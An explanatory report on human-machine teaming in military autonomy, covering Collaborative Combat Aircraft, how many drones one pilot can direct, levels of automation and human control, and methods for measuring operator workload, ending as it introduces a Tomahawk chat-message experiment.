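# Human-machine teaming in military autonomy: operator workload and performance when the enemy sets the pace

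## Why one person's capacity limits a team of machines

Human-machine teaming, which some researchers call human-autonomy teaming, is the sharing of tasks between people and partly autonomous machines that work toward one goal. Armed forces want it largely because trained people are scarce, uncrewed vehicles cost less than crewed ones, and a force can put more vehicles into a fight if each person directs several. The gain lasts only as long as each person can notice what the vehicles report, decide what they should do and send them instructions in time, and an opponent will try to make that harder.

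The US Air Force faces this problem now with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), large jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that it plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their possible missions include air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, 2025). On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a conference panel that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026). He thought people could fight this way "at scale and at tempo" only if the decisions left to them were fairly simple.

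The aircraft are well advanced. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, and to choose a main supplier of autonomy software by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In October an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to a YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype), and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The pilot directed only one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose the tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In early December four CCAs flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first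 large-force exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

The number of drones one pilot should direct is still unsettled, at least in public. In March 2023 the head of Air Combat Command told reporters that testing would start with one per fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had just announced a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs to accompany about 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s, or two per fighter. Air Force leaders also spoke of up to five. In January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said that the workable ratio was "bigger than we thought" but that the exact number was classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* also reported that Lockheed Martin's chief executive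 had said an F-35 could already control up to eight drones, and that a 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, had suggested six or seven. In July 2026 Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* still gave two as the plan. Trevithick, writing in December, cited past proposals from three to eight and could not establish which number the Air Force now expects.

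Two per fighter is a figure for sizing a fleet, while eight is the number the manufacturer says the aircraft can control. The manufacturer's figure does not show how well a pilot under attack would manage eight. None of the officials gave figures for pilots' errors, delays or workload.

Kunkel and Cropsey probably disagree less than they seem to. Kunkel credited fairly simple autonomy with cutting pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones well. Almost two years later, Cropsey spoke of a "massive cognitive load" on operators in general. Kunkel was talking about the effort of using the drones, while Cropsey was talking mostly about the information that will reach the pilot once the sensors are connected. Software can make each drone easy to direct and still leave the pilot with more reports than anyone could sort.

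Moving control from the pilot to a command centre on the ground would relieve the pilot, but the people in the command centre have limits too. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the two arrangements. It favours the cockpit for missions that need quick adjustment and the command centre for missions that need many aircraft concentrated on one objective.

### The basic terms

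The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The definition covers a fighter pilot with two collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), a commander who judges plans that an AI system proposes, and an intelligence analyst working with software that has no physical body. The Atlantic Council (2023) considers teaming with such software far more common than the pairing of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

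*Supervisory control* means directing automation intermittently, by setting goals and stepping in, instead of steering by hand. The F-22 pilot in the October test did this. US Air Force slides from 2026 describe CCAs as "battle managed" in teams and not "flown". *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, divides the supervisor's work into five roles that occur in sequence and may repeat: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A CCA test pilot, who compares the new job to a dog handler's, gives an example of intervention in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*. On one early flight, the software had to keep the aircraft inside a set area of the map. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded a pre-planned heading to lower the risk of a collision.

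*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to what that person can give, so one more radio call adds much more workload for a pilot evading a missile than for one cruising home. Fighter pilots had a high workload even before they had drones to command. Roza, in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*, quotes a historian's account of the F-16, in which the pilot faces about 20 items of information on the head-up display, about 16 choices on the control stick, and a radio full of calls from other jets and from controllers.

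*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot sees a new radar contact, recognises it as an enemy fighter closing on a friendly tanker, and works out when the tanker will come within the fighter's range. An overloaded pilot may get no further than seeing the contact.

*Tempo* is how often events require a decision and how much time is allowed for each. It is low when an operator gets two requests to approve a target in an hour and has ten minutes for each, and high when the same two requests come within one minute and allow fifteen seconds each. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commands an Air Force unit that experiments with human-machine teams, told SIGNAL Media that there are many decisions available and that they come "faster and faster". Tempo is adversarial when an opponent chooses the timing, for instance by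 sending decoys and missiles together.

### Approving, vetoing and having no part

How much work a given tempo creates for the operator depends on whether the machine must wait for the operator to act. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual operation (1) to full autonomy (10). For example, a drone's software might find an enemy radar and propose to attack it.

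At level 5 the software carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. If the operator is too busy to answer, the software does not act, so overload causes delay and missed opportunities. At level 6 the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. The drone keeps its speed when the operator falls behind, but attacks that the operator would have stopped go through. At level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own and ignores the operator, whose reaction time then has no effect on that attack. The operator can only watch, and Chen and colleagues warn that such watching breeds complacency and error.

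People often say a human is "in the loop" when the machine needs approval to act and "on the loop" when the human supervises with a veto, but they use the terms loosely. One speaker quoted by SIGNAL Media described a human on the loop who makes the final decisions, which sounds more like approval on the ten-level scale. Asking what happens if the operator does nothing is a safer way to tell the two arrangements apart.

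US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the National Academies note does not mean real-time control. A NATO working group, which the same National Academies committee cites, held that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A high tempo leaves operators less time and less understanding. An operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to veto ten attacks has the legal authority to stop each one but very little practical ability to do so.

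*A Rulebook for Surprises* notes that current Air Force manuals teach operators to approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules. Newer software can find correct solutions that the operator did not expect, so the operator has to judge whether a drone behaving unexpectedly has found a good solution or is malfunctioning. That judgement takes attention, and the paper proposes that the service count the operator's available attention as an input whenever it calculates the risk of giving a drone a task.

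### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether the machine is a teammate or a tool. Chen and Schulte (2021), in *Special issue on “Human-Autonomy Teaming in Military Contexts”*, hold that intelligent systems increasingly act as peers, because they now do planning and other mental work that people used to do. The National Academies committee bases its argument for calling the machine a teammate on interdependence. A person and an AI system can adjust to each other and cover for each other as demands change, whereas a gun or a map only improves a soldier's performance. The committee conceded in 2022 that existing systems fell well short of a good teammate, and it valued the word partly as a standard for designers to aim at. It also held that a teammate need not have equal authority or be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals.

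The committee reports an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts that designers can build a perfect teammate and expects users to end up misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and the human stays in control. The worry has some force in a cockpit, where a pilot who credits a drone with a wingman's common sense may leave it alone when it needs correcting. In *Tools or Teammates?*, a discussion that McCarthy (2023) began on a forum for human-factors specialists, Stephanie Tulk Jesso cited research in which merely giving a self-driving car a human name and voice raised people's trust in it.

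In the same discussion, Michael Rayo argued that "tool" is also a dangerous word, because it hides how software that interprets data shapes its user's thinking. Rayo designs for "joint activity" instead. Stephen Gilbert thought neither label helped much, and cared more about whether people accurately understand how the machine can help and harm them.

Whether researchers treat a drone as a tool or a teammate affects what they measure. If the drone is a tool, the obvious experiment compares pilots' speed, errors and workload with and without it. If pilot and drone are a team, those measures are not enough, because a team's performance is not the sum of individual performances. Even if the drone finds nearly every target and the pilot judges its reports well, the pair can fail because the reports arrive while the pilot is dodging a missile. Researchers then also need to record communication,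 timing and trust. An experiment by Stubbs and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, included some of these measures. Participants directed simulated exploration robots, some with the help of a "robot proxy" that assisted with planning and supervised the less autonomous robots. Those with the proxy explored more efficiently. They also felt more collaboration and understood more accurately what the robots could do, which a score for exploration alone would not have shown.

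Measuring the operator and the drone together seems the better way to find out how much one person can handle, and a researcher can do so without believing that the drone is a peer.

### From an event to a result

Models of operator performance are used to predict a chain of events in which something happens, the operator notices it, decides and acts, and the mission gains or loses. A scenario from CSIS shows how this chain can break. F-35s and their CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when a warning comes that an enemy squadron is heading for a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. Suppose the flight leader must decide whether to send the CCAs. The leader may be busy with another drone and not read the warning immediately. The leader must then weigh protecting the distant aircraft against leaving the F-35s more exposed. An order to send the CCAs has to pass through a control device and a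 radio link, and the CCAs have to fly there. If all this takes longer than the enemy needs to come within range, the CCAs will arrive too late even if sending them was the right decision.

People also decide differently under time pressure, so delay is only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Mosier and colleagues in which aircraft pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, and did not use all the cues they had. In a missile-control experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants short of time often redirected a missile that was good enough for the target instead of the best one available. That may have been sensible, since an adequate choice made in time can be better than an excellent one made too late. A model that predicts only how long people take does not account for these changes in what they decide.

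Adding vehicles gives the operator more events to handle, while adding autonomy removes some, and formulas for operator capacity are meant to estimate where the two balance. Late decisions also create work, because a drone that waits too long for an order may end up in the wrong place, and the operator then has to deal with that.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory simulators, where an experimenter can fix the number of vehicles, change the rate of events and repeat the trial. Chen and Joyner, for example, had people do a gunner's job while they handled a ground robot and answered messages from a crew. Military simulators come closer to the real task. In January 2026 the US Navy announced that F-35 pilots had used tablets to direct several CCAs at once in its Joint Simulation Environment (*Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*). Kendall, now out of office,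 told a discussion covered by Defense News (2026) that simulators with people in the cockpit are the best way to learn to use CCAs, because they allow more trials. He added that fighters with CCAs were soundly beating fighters without them and losing no crewed aircraft. These combat results are encouraging, but they come from the official who championed the programme, and they came with no ratio and no measure of the demands on the pilots.

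Exercises add real aircraft, radios and weather, but allow few repetitions. Trevithick and Altman reported that Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit said before Emerald Flag that its CCA part would be small, and that he expected lessons about trust as well as about whether the radio works. Only combat records involve an enemy who is trying to win. CCAs have no combat records yet, since the Air Force expects to field them around the end of the decade. Records of other systems can show when an order went out and what it achieved, but not how the same operator would have performed that day with one fewer vehicle.

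## How operator workload is measured

Researchers can't measure workload directly, so they infer it from what people say about a task, how they behave and how their bodies respond. An experimenter can count the vehicles and radio calls that an operator has to deal with, and this count is called the *task load*. Workload also depends on the person, so the same task load can overwhelm a novice and bore an expert.

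How well an operator does the job is a poor guide to workload until performance starts to fall. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army, explains why. At low and moderate demand, people meet each increase by trying harder, so performance stays high while workload climbs. Performance falls only when they have no more effort to add. Two pilots can therefore get the same mission score when one has plenty of capacity in reserve and the other could not handle one more radio call. Performance also suffers when demand is very low, because bored people disengage.

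### Seeing, hearing, speaking, thinking and moving

Psychologists once commonly treated attention as a single pool from which every task drew. That view has trouble explaining why most people can drive while talking but not while reading. In 1984 the psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed *multiple resource theory*, in which tasks draw on partly separate pools. As Vogl and colleagues set it out, two tasks interfere more if they

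- both involve perceiving and thinking, or both involve responding;
- use the same sense, such as sight or hearing;
- both deal with positions in space, or both deal with words;
- both need sharp central vision, or both need peripheral vision.

A driver who looks for an icon on a navigation screen in city traffic has to watch the screen and the road at once. Texting is worse because it also takes the hands, while a hands-free call shifts much of the load to the ears and voice. Similarly, a drone operator who is searching a map will cope better with a spoken report than with a written one. But the mental resources these tasks use are only partly separate, so if the spoken report calls for a hard decision, that decision will still compete with any other hard decision the operator is making.

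Performance on some tasks does not improve with more effort. An operator cannot sharpen a blurred sensor image by concentrating, and so may identify targets in it poorly while still having attention to spare.

US Army modellers used a simpler division into visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor workload, and later split psychomotor workload into speech and movement. Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) argue in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* that a machine needs an estimate for each component to help in the right way. A single total might look moderate when the operator can't take in any more visually but has nothing to listen to, in which case the machine should give its reports aloud.

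### Ratings after the event

The standard rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments in which people had judged ten possible sources of workload, in tasks that ranged from simple mental exercises to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six scales:

- *mental demand*: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took;
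- *physical demand*: how much pushing, pulling and other bodily activity it took;
- *temporal demand*: how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of events;
- *performance*: how successful the person felt;
- *effort*: how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well;
- *frustration*: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt.

People rate each scale by marking a line with 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a higher mark always means more workload. This order has confused some people, according to NASA's instruction booklet.

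The original method then weights the ratings. The person sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose an operator gives ratings of 90 for temporal demand, 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 40 for performance, 50 for frustration and 10 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The weighted score is 1,110 ÷ 15, or 74. Many researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a paper on forecasting scores with simulated people, describes this as common practice. The raw score in the example is about 57, because the low rating for physical demand now counts as much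 as the high rating for temporal demand.

The NASA Task Load Index weights its six scales through 15 pairwise choices. If a person's choices are consistent with one another, the weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much the person thinks the scales differ in importance. No scale can then count for more than a third of the total. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) let 20 F/A-18 pilots set weights more freely, and one pilot gave mental demand almost half of the total weight.

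The same study examined how much of the questionnaire fighter pilots need, using data from 711 of 716 simulator missions. Physical demand had the lowest average weight (0.08 out of 1), which is unsurprising in a simulator that does not move. A plain average of the other five scales ranked the missions almost exactly as the full raw score did (a rank correlation of 0.98), while an average of only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration had a correlation of 0.83. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each short score is part of the full score. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend checking the short versions against independent measures such as heart and brain signals. Physical demand might well matter in a real aircraft under high acceleration.

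Operators usually give TLX ratings minutes after the event. Relying on memory may be less of a problem than expected. In two simulations, NASA found that ratings people gave later, while watching a replay, agreed closely with those they had given during the task. A bigger problem is that a single score for a 40-minute mission can hide the two minutes in which the operator was overwhelmed.

Factors other than workload also affect ratings. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on brain measurement, lists people's wish to give the expected answer, their misunderstanding of the questions and their limited insight into their own minds. It adds that answering questions can wake up someone who has become drowsy during a dull task. NASA's booklet notes that some people assume their workload was low if they did well.

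Averaging the six NASA Task Load Index ratings into a total makes sense only if a ten-point difference means the same amount everywhere on a scale and on every scale. Nobody has shown that ten points of frustration equal ten points of time pressure. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) make this kind of objection in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. The objection is a good reason to report the six ratings alongside the total. It matters less when the same people rate one condition higher than another on nearly every scale, which is a common finding.

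### A second task

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves unused. While supervising drones, the operator might also press a button whenever a light comes on, or answer chat messages. The experimenter records reaction times, errors and missed signals, and compares them with the same operator's results on the secondary task alone. If the usual half-second response takes a second and a half during a drone attack, the attack is using capacity that the operator would otherwise have free. Each response provides an immediate measurement, but a steady average requires several in a row.

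Vogl and colleagues rate the secondary-task method as sensitive and good at showing which capacity is under strain, but intrusive. Multiple resource theory explains why the choice of second task matters. An operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still answer spoken questions promptly, and an experimenter who used only spoken questions would wrongly conclude that the operator had capacity to spare. The second task also adds to the workload it is supposed to measure, and some people protect it at the expense of the main task, so experimenters have to record performance on both.

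### Heart, pupils and brain

Physiological measures need no answer from the operator, and most run continuously. For example, electrodes on the chest detect each heartbeat, and software calculates the heart rate and how much the intervals between beats vary. Mental effort tends to raise the rate and make the beats more regular. The response is slow, so in one trial Fortune and colleagues held each level of demand for five minutes to give bodily signals time to change. Heart activity also changes for reasons other than mental effort. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites an experiment in which squatting raised heart rate, and notes that physical effort can also hide a mental load. Fear and heat affect the heart too, and a combat pilot may experience a lot of both.

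Eye-tracking cameras record pupil width and where the person looks. Pupils widen within about a second of mental effort, much faster than the heart responds, but they react even more strongly to light. Pupil width can also be misleading when workload is very high. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of the video game Pong in which scores fell steadily as the game got harder, while the players' pupils first widened and then narrowed again. A system that treated narrow pupils as a sign of low workload would have underestimated the workload when the game was hardest.

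Two methods record brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages on the scalp, and software splits them into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and estimates changes in blood oxygen from the light that returns. EEG follows changes within seconds, but fNIRS is slower because blood flow takes time to respond. Eye movements, muscle activity and electrical noise contaminate EEG, and head movement disturbs both.

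Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, compared eight kinds of bodily measurement at once. They put airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator for an hour and analysed data from 14 of them, after excluding two who were too sleepy. The pilots held their altitude while hearing a new heading about every 22 seconds. At the easiest level they set the heading they had just heard, and at the hardest they set the one from three commands earlier, so they had to keep several in memory. EEG, fNIRS, heart rate and the interval between beats distinguished the difficulty levels best. Some measures worked better at low workload and others at high, so the researchers recommend combining them. They also say that no study has yet found a set of sensors that is clearly the best.

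Conditions in the experiment were easier on the sensors than those in a fighter cockpit would be. The pilots sat still in simulated good weather, and the researchers cleaned up the EEG data afterwards, partly by expert judgement. Even so, two pilots' eye-tracking files were corrupted, and the researchers had to leave six electrodes off the EEG cap to make room for the eye-tracking glasses.

### Speech

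Operators already wear microphones, so voice data is easy to collect. When a task gets harder, people change the speed, volume and pitch of their speech. Fortune and colleagues tried to use these changes to continuously estimate *speech workload*, the part of workload that comes from having to talk.

Every second, the software analyzes the last five seconds of sound. If it detects no voice, it returns zero. Otherwise it calculates the speaking rate, plus the average and variation of loudness, pitch and voice activity. A neural network turns these seven numbers into an estimate from 0 to 4. The calculation took about 0.3 seconds on a desktop computer from 2013, which is fast enough to update the estimate every second.

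The data came from two earlier experiments. In the first, 30 people spent two days on a NASA multitasking test, which combined four tasks modelled on supervising an uncrewed aircraft: tracking, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls aloud. The experimenters varied the load, for example from one abnormal gauge or button a minute in the easiest condition to 20 in the hardest. In the second, 18 people worked beside a robot in a disaster-response exercise, searching for hazardous materials and collecting samples.

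To train and test the network, the researchers needed a "true" speech workload for every moment. They took it from IMPRINT Pro, a modelling tool that predicted when each participant should be speaking. These predictions were often wrong because participants answered late, missed calls or thought aloud. The researchers therefore also reported results for only the moments when the prediction and their own voice detector agreed on whether there was speech. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average predicted workload.

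| Test | Correlation, all data | Error, all data | Error, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, on a different day | 0.09 | 279% | 49% |
| People left out of the training | 0.08 | 330% | 25% |
| Trained on the multitasking test, tested on the robot exercise | 0.04 | 214% | 61% |
| Trained on the robot exercise, tested on the multitasking test | 0.07 | 302% | 40% |

The researchers had hoped for errors below 5%, but no overall figure came close. Two conditions met the target, with errors under 0.4%, but only in the filtered data for familiar people. Filtering makes the task much easier because the software's estimate and the prediction are both zero for every silence it keeps, which counts as a perfect estimate. In the easiest condition of the same test, the average estimate was twice the predicted value (1.67 against 0.84). The researchers suspect that the software mistook simple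 speech for complex speech. If so, it was mostly detecting that someone was talking and gave little information about how demanding the speech was. The voice detector was also weak, finding only 42% of the speech when checked against a better one.

In that analysis, adding breathing rate and "um"s to sound raised the correlation over all the data only from 0.33 to 0.34.

Over whole conditions on the second day of the multitasking test, the average unfiltered estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.48 to 1.13 as the load increased. The software may be able to track how much an operator has to talk over several minutes, but these data do not show that it can detect a moment of overload. Fortune and colleagues call their method robust, which seems too generous given these results.

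### Workload that outlasts its cause

All these methods are complicated by *hysteresis*, in which the same demand produces a different workload depending on whether the person was busier or less busy beforehand. Workload may stay high after a busy spell because people do not relax at once and may still be dealing with unfinished tasks. For quiet spells, Vogl and colleagues describe a theory that attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do, which leaves the person less able to meet a sudden demand.

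Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, looked for hysteresis in people watching swarms of drones. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

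After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the swarm had been that size all along. Hunt and colleagues call this a "workload residue". After a small increase, the ratings were no higher, as if people had eased into the larger swarm. Neither change affected accuracy much. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy dropped after increases and improved after decreases. The researchers suggest that a big change makes the operator start afresh, and that designers could add drones gradually and remove them in large groups.

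That advice is premature. The paper shows averages with error bars but no effect sizes or significance tests. Its third hypothesis was that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline, but the ratings were closer to the baseline after larger jumps. The researchers count the hypothesis as supported only because they interpret the shrinking difference as a mental reset. Habit could also explain the results for small changes. Someone who has just answered "5" may answer "5" again when the next clip is only slightly different, which would produce both the residue and the easing-in without any lasting strain. Heart or brain measurements could help distinguish habit from lasting strain.

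Earlier workload does not always harm later performance. Hunt and colleagues cite previous research on drone control in which people did better when workload varied than when it stayed constant. Either way, if an experiment always presents its conditions in the same order, or without rest between them, its results will mix the effect of the current demand with that of the previous one.

### Why measures disagree about the same person

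Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared how the same 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. The participants were postgraduates and research staff, nine women and nine men. In each trial, up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second, and participants reported how many there were, where they were and in what order they came. These vehicles approached the car from eight positions on one level and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. Participants did each task with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. After every trial they filled in NASA-TLX and a questionnaire on situation awareness.

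Average workload was 4.7 for the car and 5.6 for the drone, a large and reliable difference (F(1,17) = 25.2, p < 0.001). Partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside, was 0.60. Self-rated awareness was lower for the drone, with a partial eta-squared of 0.29. Flight itself may not have caused these differences, because the drone task also had more positions to watch and a more complicated vibration code.

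Compared with camera views alone, awareness scores on the questionnaires were 0.77 standard deviations higher with the vest alone and 0.80 higher with both, but workload scores hardly changed (partial eta-squared 0.04, p = 0.46). Multiple resource theory would predict this, since touch does not compete with vision. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improves awareness without adding workload, but the study had only a 39% chance of detecting a workload effect of the size it observed, so it could have missed a small increase. All the outcomes were ratings, which do not show whether people with the vest located the threats more accurately.

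The awareness score is partly a workload score. It adds people's ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they could supply, then subtracts their rating of how demanding it was. With camera views alone, the score fell from 21.3 for the car to 16.0 for the drone. Higher demand lowered it by about 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while an increase in the attention people supplied raised it by 2.4. Much of the apparent loss of awareness therefore reflects people's reports that the task was harder. Demand ratings also correlated with NASA-TLX scores in all six conditions, with coefficients from 0.55 to 0.90.

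Measures from different families have more reasons to disagree. A pilot who works harder to keep up will have a faster heart rate and a higher TLX score but the same performance, while one who gives up may feel relieved as performance collapses. Pupil size responds in a second and heart rate over minutes, while a questionnaire covers the whole mission. The 2022 survey *Human Mental Workload* found no single reliable and valid framework for combining such results, and noted that each kind of measure gives only part of the answer. Averaging them into one index would lose useful information. For example, if performance is steady while heart rate and workload ratings climb, the operator is probably using up reserves, and adding another drone would be unwise.

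### Measures for use in the field

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), Wojton, Vickers and colleagues advise US defence testers to use measures that are relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective. Measures used in the field also have to work despite movement and noise, and when the operator has no time for them.

Short workload ratings are practical if pilots give them during a lull. The airline pilots in the German study gave theirs aloud after each block of flying, and a three-question TLX would take a fighter pilot little time after landing. Neither method can warn of overload during an attack. An artificial secondary task is unsuitable for combat, but a real duty can replace it. For example, the aircraft can log how long the pilot takes to answer routine calls or to approve a drone's request. Logging these delays adds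 no work for the pilot, and the delays bear directly on the mission.

Heart rate looks like the most practical bodily measure because a chest strap is light and tolerates movement fairly well. It has to be read alongside a record of physical effort, and it cannot distinguish overload from alarm, though *Windows into the mind* (2026) points out that a startled pilot may need different help from an overloaded one. Eye tracking is plausible where the light is steady, as in a ground control station. EEG and fNIRS performed well in the simulator, but for now they are better suited to checking simpler measures there than to use in flight. Speech would need no new equipment, but it provides no data when the operator is silent, and overload may cause that silence.

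## Message handling as a duty and as a test

Nearly everyone who supervises machines already has to answer messages, so experimenters can use this duty to measure spare capacity without adding an artificial secondary task. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulator in which one person commands a team protecting a political convoy in hostile territory. Three computer-simulated operators help control three drones that search for missiles, and an outside strike team attacks the threats they find. The commander exchanges messages with the operators and the strike team, and also has to watch several large displays that show the state of the convoy, the drones and the operators.

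### What operators receive

The messages are of roughly four kinds:

- *orders*, such as an instruction to send two drones to a new area;
- *queries*, such as a question about how much fuel a drone has left;
- *status reports*, such as a drone's position or a fault in its camera;
- *background information*, such as a change in the weather at a distant base.

Orders and queries need a response, while most status reports and background messages need none. The operator usually has to read a message to find out which kind it is, so even a useless message takes some time.

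One message can also make work for several people. Bistarkey (2015), in *Mission Command*, describes a helicopter crew over Iraq who radioed that four insurgents were planting a bomb. Soldiers in the command post wrote out the report by hand as it came in and passed the information around the room. Someone then had to brief the brigade commander.

The US Navy moved much of this traffic from radio to text chat during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Heacox, Moore and colleagues (2004) report in *Real-time Online Communications* that about 2,500 operators used more than 400 chat rooms in the Iraq war of 2003. They surveyed 183 Navy chat users in May 2003. Most used chat for at least seven hours a day, six or seven days a week, and the average user followed six sessions at once.

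Many of these users liked chat because they could scroll back to check what someone had written, and because text was easier to follow than a radio channel full of static and unfamiliar accents. But 80% said that losing the thread when a connection dropped had harmful consequences. Some reported that people gave orders in private messages and then forgot to tell others who needed to know. Others found it harder to maintain situation awareness while watching several rooms. Many had received no training in chat. Eovito found in a 2006 Naval Postgraduate School thesis that chat had spread through the services ad hoc, to fill gaps in their command systems, so it seems unlikely that anyone had worked out how many rooms one person could follow.

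### Building a message-handling task

To turn this duty into a test, an experimenter writes a script of messages and decides when each will arrive, how urgent it is, whether it concerns the participant, what reply it needs and by when.

The arrival rate of events sets the pace. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used a modified version of NASA's multitasking test, with either 9 or 18 scripted events in each two-minute trial. Participants lost money for every second that an item such as a radio frequency stayed at the wrong setting. A penalty that grows by the second gives people a reason to deal with every item quickly instead of leaving some until later, as a fixed deadline encourages them to do.

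The relevance of messages can vary separately from their arrival rate. Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control*, describe a chat experiment at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that varied the total message rate but held constant the rate of messages addressed to the participant. The total rate still affected performance on some tasks, even when the extra messages contained nothing the participant needed.

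The reply a message requires determines what the task measures. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), people supervising two ground robots also had to file a "spot report" by counting the people, vehicles, bags, barrels and antennas in a still picture. The pictures had nothing to do with the robots, so the counting was purely a distraction. An experimenter can instead ask about the vehicles under the operator's control, which is more realistic and also tests situation awareness. But a slow reply is then harder to interpret, because the operator may have been busy or may have had to search the display for the answer.

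The experimenter sets the *priority* of messages relative to the main task, usually by instruction, and scores the replies for delay, accuracy and omissions. An average delay that leaves out omissions can hide a drop in performance. Suppose an operator gets ten queries in a quiet period and ten in a busy one, each with a 30-second deadline. The operator answers all ten in the quiet period, taking an average of 8 seconds each, but answers only six in the busy period, taking an average of 9 seconds each. The average delay for answered queries rises by only one second. If each of the four missed queries counts as 30 seconds, the average for the busy period is (6 × 9 + 4 × 30) ÷ 10, or 17.4 seconds, more than twice the quiet figure.

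Spoken messages can serve the same purpose but are much harder to score. Sanders (2003) reports in *Measurement Methods for Human Performance in Command and Control Simulation Experiments* that analysts studying a four-person US Army command group needed about a day to code each recorded hour of talk. Sanders used software to count the words and estimated speaking time from the count. With text chat, the experimenter's software can record when each message arrived and when the operator answered it.

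### The Tomahawk experiment

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports the best-known test of this kind. It used a simulator for the Tactical Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. Cummings wanted to avoid secondary tasks that feel artificial, such as tapping a key or estimating time. Navy ships already used chat, so sailors would find it normal to receive questions that way.

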